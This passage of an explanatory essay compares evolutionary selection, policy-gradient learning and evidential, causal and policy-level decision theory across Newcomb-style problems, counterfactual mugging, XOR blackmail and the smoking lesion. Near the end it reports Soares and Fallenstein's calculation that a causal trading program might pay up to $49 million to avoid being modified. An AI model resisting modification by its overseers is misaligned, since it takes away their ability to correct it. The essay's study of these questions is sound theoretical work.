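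These parts resemble the score part and the predictor part of the policy gradient. As with the policy gradient, the conflict disappears under random matching if the payoff matrix is symmetric. In this game, assortment changes who receives the benefits, and so which type grows, but not the average payoff, because every cooperator still gives away 3 and loses 1. At r = 0.2, universal cooperation would still give everyone 2, but selection leads to universal defection.

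### Correlations that selection follows anyway

Conditional fitness includes every correlation between a type and its surroundings, whatever the cause. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, Hamilton says it makes no difference whether altruists meet because they are related, because they recognize each other, or because the gene for altruism also affects where they settle. Because the cause doesn't matter, selection can favour a trait that does nothing for its owner.

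Suppose the predictors on the north shore of a lake fill every opaque box and those on the south shore fill none, regardless of who is choosing. Two-boxing then yields 5 more on either shore. By historical accident, 90% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers live in the north. Children inherit their parent's disposition and stay on the same shore, and each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff.

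| Generation | Share of one-boxers | Average payoff of one-boxers | Average payoff of two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 56% | 10 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 58% | 10 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 54% | 10 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 46% | 10 | 14.5 |

One-boxing spreads for two generations, although it never benefits anybody. Then northern two-boxers, who were best off from the start, become common enough to reverse the trend. Someone who compared the two types' payoffs in generation 0 without accounting for where people lived would have recommended one-boxing.

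The misleading correlation can also persist. If a gene makes 90% of its carriers settle in the north and also makes them one-box, while only 20% of everyone else settles there, one-boxers earn 9 on average and two-boxers 7 in every generation. This advantage lasts until a mutation produces carriers who still prefer the north but take both boxes. They earn 14 on average and replace the rest.

In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there is "selection of" one-boxers but "selection for" living in the north. Jerry Fodor argued that Darwinian explanations need claims about "selection for" a trait and that Darwinian theory cannot supply them. Sober (2008) rejects this argument in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. In the lake example, what happens to the mutant distinguishes the two traits.

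Researchers also disagree about how to describe the causes of altruism. One method counts the help a cooperator tends to receive, and another counts the help it gives, weighted by relatedness. In the prisoner's dilemma, both come to 3r. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that only the second method separates the causes clearly, and compares it with causal decision theory. So kin selection can be read causally even though Skyrms's formula looks evidential.

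### Random perturbations as an experiment

Evolution strategies remove the accidental correlations because the learner draws its perturbations at random. If it tests altered policies on both shores of the lake, the noise added to a policy is independent of the shore where that policy is tested. The estimated slope in the probability of one-boxing averages −5 from the first round. With 30 altered copies, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.18 between one direction of the noise and the shore, but the learner draws new noise every round, so these errors cancel over time. In the lake population, by contrast, children inherit the correlation along with the disposition.

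Randomizing keeps the correlations that the policy itself produces, such as a predictor's response to each altered policy.

A genetic algorithm falls between the two. Its mutations are random, but it copies survivors whole, including parameters that had no influence on their success. Under an evolution strategy, a parameter with no effect on the reward has an average update of zero. In a genetic algorithm, an individual that won because it faced easy test cases passes on all its parameters, and the advantage persists if its descendants face the same cases. Drawing new test cases for every individual in each generation removes this source of error.

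Assortment also matters for evolution strategies when altered policies play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a policy plays a copy with the same noise in a fraction r of its games and an independently altered copy in the rest. Cooperating more lowers the policy's payoff by 1 per unit of probability. More cooperation from its partner raises that payoff by 3 per unit, but the partner's change is correlated with the policy's noise only in games against the copy with the same noise, so the estimated slope is 3r − 1. If every altered policy plays only against itself, the learner comes to cooperate. If each plays a random member of a group of 30 that includes itself, r is 1/30, the slope is −0.9, and the learner comes to defect.

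## When does optimizing in advance agree with evidential decision theory?

An agent can apply evidential decision theory (EDT) to its next act or to its whole policy. For acts, EDT compares values of E(U | A = a), as described earlier, and for policies it compares values of E(U | policy = π), the agent's expected utility given that its policy is π. This second expectation equals J as long as the policy is linked to the reward only through the agent's own actions and the environment's response to the policy. Applying EDT to acts often gives a different answer.

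### What an act reveals about its agent

In the 10/0/15/5 version of Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent is certain that it one-boxes with probability 0.8, and the predictor acts on a separate sample from that policy. The agent's act then gives no evidence about what is in the box. Act-level EDT assigns a value of 8 to one-boxing and 13 to two-boxing, so it recommends two-boxing, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

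An agent that is unsure of its policy can learn about it from its act. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a program that one-boxes 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time. If it one-boxes, it is probably the first program, and the box is full with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.18. One-boxing is now worth 8.2 and two-boxing 5 + 1.8 = 6.8, so act-level EDT one-boxes.

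One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the agent is very uncertain about its own policy. If the two programs one-box 60% and 40% of the time, the probability of a full box is 0.52 given one-boxing and 0.48 given two-boxing, so two-boxing is better, with an expected payoff of 9.8 against 5.2. In general, let m be the average of the agent's beliefs about its probability of one-boxing and v their variance. The probability of a full box is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by v/(m(1 − m)), and with these prizes that difference has to exceed one half for one-boxing to be better. An agent that watches its own behaviour for long enough will learn its policy, and v will shrink to zero.

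Philosophers have used the same idea to defend EDT. Huttegger imagines a person who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the opaque box is full. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated reasoner can always use her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires in place of the tickle, because whatever allows the predictor to foresee her choice must work through them. Philosophers call this substitute a metatickle. For a program that knows its own π, π is the metatickle, since the action and the predictor's sample are independent once π is known.

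This defence fails if the predictor sees more than the policy. If the predictor also has the agent's random seed, the act reveals what is in the box. An agent that knows it one-boxes 80% of the time still doesn't know which act it will take. One-boxing is then worth 10 and two-boxing 5, so act-level EDT one-boxes.

The standard policy-gradient estimator behaves the same way. If the agent acts in every episode, the estimator's average update depends only on the average reward after each action under the current policy. Act-level EDT compares these same averages when the agent knows its policy.

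### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole plan

When an agent acts several times, it has to decide how much of its future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that is part of its environment. A hidden state s, such as the contents of the opaque box, can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. After a history h, the agent needs the probability of its next observation e. The paper defines three versions:

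- action-evidential: μ(e | h, a), which conditions on the next action a
- policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π), which also conditions on everything the agent plans to do later
- causal: μ(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action

The value of a plan is the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of continuing from there. The action-evidential and causal agents differ only in that the action-evidential agent updates its belief about s on the action it is considering.

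Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan gives the same next-step probabilities as intervening on the next action, so there is only one causal version. An intervention carries no evidence about the hidden state s, so adding future interventions doesn't change these probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier point that causal reasoning about a policy, before the prediction is made, recommends one-boxing. In their model the hidden state is fixed before any action, so the agent's plan can't cause it.

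The two evidential versions can disagree, and conditioning on more of the policy can make the agent do worse. In the paper's example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. A doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee, and the agent may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant but is evidence of infection, so neither evidential agent would pet it. From the start, the policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent does best, because it sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

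An evidential agent that conditions on its future plan can still disagree with optimization in advance. In another example, the agent is allowed to look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. A policy that maximizes J has no reason to avoid looking, since it one-boxes either way. The disagreement arises because the policy-evidential agent also conditions on what it has already seen, and J doesn't.

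### Six problems

In several well-known problems, the three standards don't all give the same answer. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one if it expects that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the small prize behind. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue someone dying in a desert only if he predicts that they will pay him once they are safe in town. In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding money, and its arrival means either that a disaster has happened or that the recipient will pay, but not both. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless.

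| Problem | What the agent knows when it acts | Best policy in advance (J) | Act-level EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Nothing about the box | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Transparent Newcomb | The box is full | One-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It is safe in town | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin went against it | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
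| XOR blackmail | The letter has arrived | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Nothing about the lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

The EDT column assumes that the act is evidence, so the agent either doesn't know its policy exactly or faces a predictor that foresees the act itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts for that problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to match the J column in problems like these. The theory's agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, counting the effects wherever something computes that function.

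Act-level EDT agrees with J only in the first row. In transparent Newcomb, the hitchhiker problem and counterfactual mugging, the agent has already learned the fact that its policy influenced, so its act gives no further evidence about that fact. With the 10/0/15/5 prizes in transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full large box takes both boxes, because that earns 15 instead of 10. An agent known to do this always finds the large box empty and earns 5, while one that leaves the small prize earns 10.

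### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed this problem in the online post *Counterfactual Mugging*. The predictor, which he calls Omega, asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. As calculated earlier, the slope of J with respect to p, the probability of paying, is −50 + 5,000 = 4,950.

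The standard estimator finds only the −50, because on tails the agent takes no action that it could credit with the $10,000. On heads, paying earns −100 and refusing earns 0. Measured as a slope in p, the score of paying is 1/p, so the average update is

½ × p × (1/p) × (−100) = −50

The learner stops paying, and its average return falls to zero. An evidential agent that has been asked for money also compares −100 with 0 and refuses.

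According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such requests. Repetition can also change what paying causes. Suppose that on tails the predictor expects the agent to do whatever it did the last time it was asked. An average of one toss lands tails between requests, so paying $100 earns an average of $10,000 later, if the agent doesn't discount. A causal agent would pay, and so would a standard learner that credits actions with later rewards. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the offer is made only once. He also stipulates that the agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it can't commit beforehand.

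### XOR blackmail

A version of this problem appears as "Evidential Blackmail" in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor knows whether it has happened, and also knows what the agent would do on receiving a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter, which explains all of this, if there is no disaster and the agent would pay, or if there is a disaster and the agent would refuse. Let p be the probability of paying, and suppose the predictor foresees the act the agent will draw:

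| Disaster | Agent's act if it gets a letter | Probability | Letter sent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pay | 0.99p | Yes | −1,000 |
| No | Refuse | 0.99(1 − p) | No | 0 |
| Yes | Pay | 0.01p | No | −1,000,000 |
| Yes | Refuse | 0.01(1 − p) | Yes | −1,000,000 |

Adding up the rows gives

J(p) = −990p − 10,000p − 10,000(1 − p) = −10,000 − 990p

The slope is −990 because the disaster happens 1% of the time under every policy, and an agent that pays also loses $1,000 in the other 99%.

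Now suppose a learner records only the episodes in which a letter arrives, since those are the only ones in which it acts. It sees the first and last rows. The score is 1/p after paying and −1/(1 − p) after refusing, so its average update is

0.99p × (1/p) × (−1,000) + 0.01(1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × (−1,000,000) = −990 + 10,000 = +9,010

The learner learns to pay. An evidential agent reasons from the same two rows. If it pays, there was no disaster and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, the disaster happened and it loses $1,000,000. The log leaves out the third row, in which the agent would have paid but the disaster struck and no letter came. Including that row adds 0.01p × (1/p) × (−1,000,000) = −10,000, which brings the total back to −990.

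The push toward paying can depend on details that usually don't matter, such as the baseline. Subtracting a baseline usually leaves the average update unchanged because the score averages zero. Here it doesn't average zero, because the letters select some acts more often than others. At p = 0.5, the average reward over the recorded episodes is −10,990, and subtracting it raises the push from 9,010 to 19,780.

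In the original version, the baseline changes the sign of the update. Soares and Fallenstein's agent is a wealthy stock-trading program, the chance of a disaster is 0.4%, the damage is $150 million and the demand is $100 million. Without a baseline, the update from the recorded letters is −99.6 + 0.6 = −99.0 million, so the learner refuses. With the average reward as a baseline and p = 0.5, the update is about +0.4 million, so it pays. Subtracting the average reward over letters always favours the act with the higher average reward among those letters, which is the act EDT recommends. An actor-critic learner would do this by default, since its critic would estimate the value of having received a letter.

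The problem disappears if the predictor draws a separate sample from the policy. The letter then arrives with probability 0.01 + 0.98p regardless of what the agent does next, and paying loses $1,000 each time. At p = 0.5 the standard estimator gives a slope of −500 and the true slope is −990. Both are negative, so the learner refuses, as does an evidential agent that knows its own policy. A predictor that foresees the actual act therefore corrects the standard learner in Newcomb's problem but misleads it in XOR blackmail. In the first, the agent acts in every episode and the prediction changes the prize, while in the second the prediction changes only which episodes the agent sees.

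Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither the tickle defence nor a ratifiability test stops EDT from paying a blackmailer of this kind. If the predictor foresees the act perfectly, paying is still linked to good news even for an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires.

### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and others 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. Smokers average $109,000 and non-smokers $892,000, so an agent that treats its choice as evidence will abstain.

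Changing someone's policy doesn't change whether they have the lesion, so the slope of J in the probability of smoking is +$1,000, and J agrees with CDT. Policy-level EDT still disagrees with J if the lesion influences which policy a person has, because learning that one's policy is to smoke is then as bad a sign as learning that one has smoked. This is the exception mentioned at the start, where something besides the environment's response connects the policy with the reward. If a programmer chooses the parameters without regard to the lesion, or a search method perturbs them at random, that connection disappears and policy-level EDT agrees with J.

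A policy-gradient learner that runs its own policy also correctly learns to smoke. Its random draw decides whether it smokes, and the draw is independent of the lesion, so smoking earns $1,000 more on average. A learner trained on records of other people's choices would find that smokers earn $783,000 less, and could learn to abstain. Natural selection can make a similar error when a trait and good fortune share a cause.

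Sjölander treats the smoking lesion as an example of what statisticians call confounding. Suppose agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. Sjölander proves that a population following CDT then does at least as well on average as one following any theory that recommends the same act to everyone, including EDT. The smoking lesion meets the second condition, but Newcomb's problem may not, because the predictor can respond to the theory itself.

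Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with two contracts. One binds a CDT agent to one-box and takes effect before the prediction, and the other binds it to abstain from smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. The agent would sign the contract to one-box because it makes a full box more likely, but it would turn down the contract to abstain because signing wouldn't improve its health.

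### How early is "in advance"?

Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and fines the signer $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if it is offered the contract before the prediction, and ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. It won't sign after the prediction. An evidential agent never needs the contract, because it one-boxes anyway.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the right moment can be very early. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing at any time after the birth, however long before the boxes appear. They define the best policy in advance evidentially, by what to expect given that the agent has the policy, whether or not adopting it could still cause anything.

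A prediction from DNA can resemble either Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion. If the predictor only checks for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers, the case resembles the lesion, because someone with the gene who decided to two-box would still find the box full. A predictor that could work out from the DNA how the person will eventually reason is closer to a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a prediction depends on the agent's decision if the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, even one built long ago, whereas a lesion contains no such model.

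The same question arises for a learning program if the predictor reads its initial parameters. Suppose the predictor samples from the policy before training, when it one-boxes half the time. The box is then full half the time whatever the program learns, so the slope of J in the trained policy's probability of one-boxing is −5. If the predictor instead reproduces the whole training run and samples from the resulting policy, the slope is +5, even though the prediction was complete before training began. J depends on what the predictor would output under a different policy, which the order of events doesn't determine.

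Soares and Fallenstein use timing to argue that CDT can't repair itself. They describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless a trading program pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays, and the researcher, knowing this, releases it. If the agent can commit to refusing before the researcher studies its code, CDT recommends committing.

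Suppose the researcher already has the agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will commit. From the agent's standpoint, committing can't change what that copy of the code does. CDT therefore advises against committing, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. A causal agent benefits from changing itself only when the predictor studies it after the change.

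### The prior behind the average

J is an average, so it also depends on how likely the agent thinks each situation is. In counterfactual mugging, let w be the probability of tails, the side on which the agent can win. The slope of J is 10,000w − 100(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and updates on it has w = 0, and its slope is −100. In this problem, J therefore differs from the other two theories only in the value of w it uses.

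*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, since a fair coin is uncertain only to someone who doesn't know how it landed, and the agent knows. For a learning program there is at least a practical answer, because w is the share of training episodes in which the coin lands tails. If every training episode begins with the request for money, even a learner with the full gradient learns to refuse.

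The probabilities of meeting different predictors also matter. In the discussion of Nesov's post *counterfactual mugging*, a commenter imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets Omega with probability m and No-mega with probability n, the slope of J is 4,950m − 10,000n, so paying is best only if Omega is more than about twice as likely as No-mega. Another participant replied that once Omega has appeared, the chance that it exists is about 1, while No-mega remains very unlikely. That reply is reasonable for an agent that updates on what it sees, but an updateless agent has to use the probabilities from before either predictor appeared.

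### Should an agent ignore what it has seen?

The most direct argument for choosing a policy in advance is that it can't do worse on average, as long as the agent's prior is right. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects a policy can always choose one that responds to its observations, but an agent that re-evaluates its acts after each observation can't always behave as if it had selected a policy. CDT also recommends that an agent make commitments when it can. Several commenters on Nesov's post applied this argument to themselves, saying that if they would want to be the sort of person who pays, they should pay when the time comes.

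A commenter on the post proposed a symmetric version that appeals to people who care only about what actually happens to them. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay on both sides ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. Paying no longer means giving up money for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen, so the symmetric version is weaker evidence for paying in Nesov's version, where the agent who sees heads only loses. Act-level EDT can also recommend paying in the symmetric version without being updateless, if the agent thinks its choice on heads is good evidence of what it would have done on tails.

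One commenter objected that the agent has information its earlier self lacked, and that rational people are supposed to use new information. Others pointed out that the argument does not depend on the stakes being small. One asked whether a person should also kill fifteen people because Omega would have given them something far more valuable had the coin landed the other way. Someone who accepts J as the standard has to say yes if the prize is large enough and they trust the prior, unless their values rule out such trades. The reply that one would sooner doubt Omega, or one's own sanity, changes the probabilities but not the principle.

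The strength of these objections depends largely on who is choosing. A programmer who must install a policy before the coin toss faces both outcomes, and so has an ordinary reason to maximize J. An agent that has already seen heads faces only one, so it needs some further reason to act on the programmer's calculation. A program with fixed parameters will act on that calculation whether or not it has such a reason.

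An agent that reasons for itself also has to decide how much to think before it chooses a policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), the agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs it briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to pick a policy, which determines how the agent uses the results of a much longer run. In XOR blackmail, it picks a policy of refusing, because the probability of disaster is the same whether its policy is to pay or refuse. In a counterfactual mugging where the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic, it pays if the early run was too short to work out the answer.

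A shorter early run makes the agent pay in more of these cases, but the agent then chooses its policy using worse beliefs about everything else. The post calls this a real trade-off and gives no rule for how long the run should be. In a later comment, abramdemski says that an agent that ignores too much could hand control to beings that, on our view, don't exist, while one that takes too much into account could miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does. Another commenter doubts that any general rule is possible, because the agent would need to know in advance which information it will wish it had ignored.
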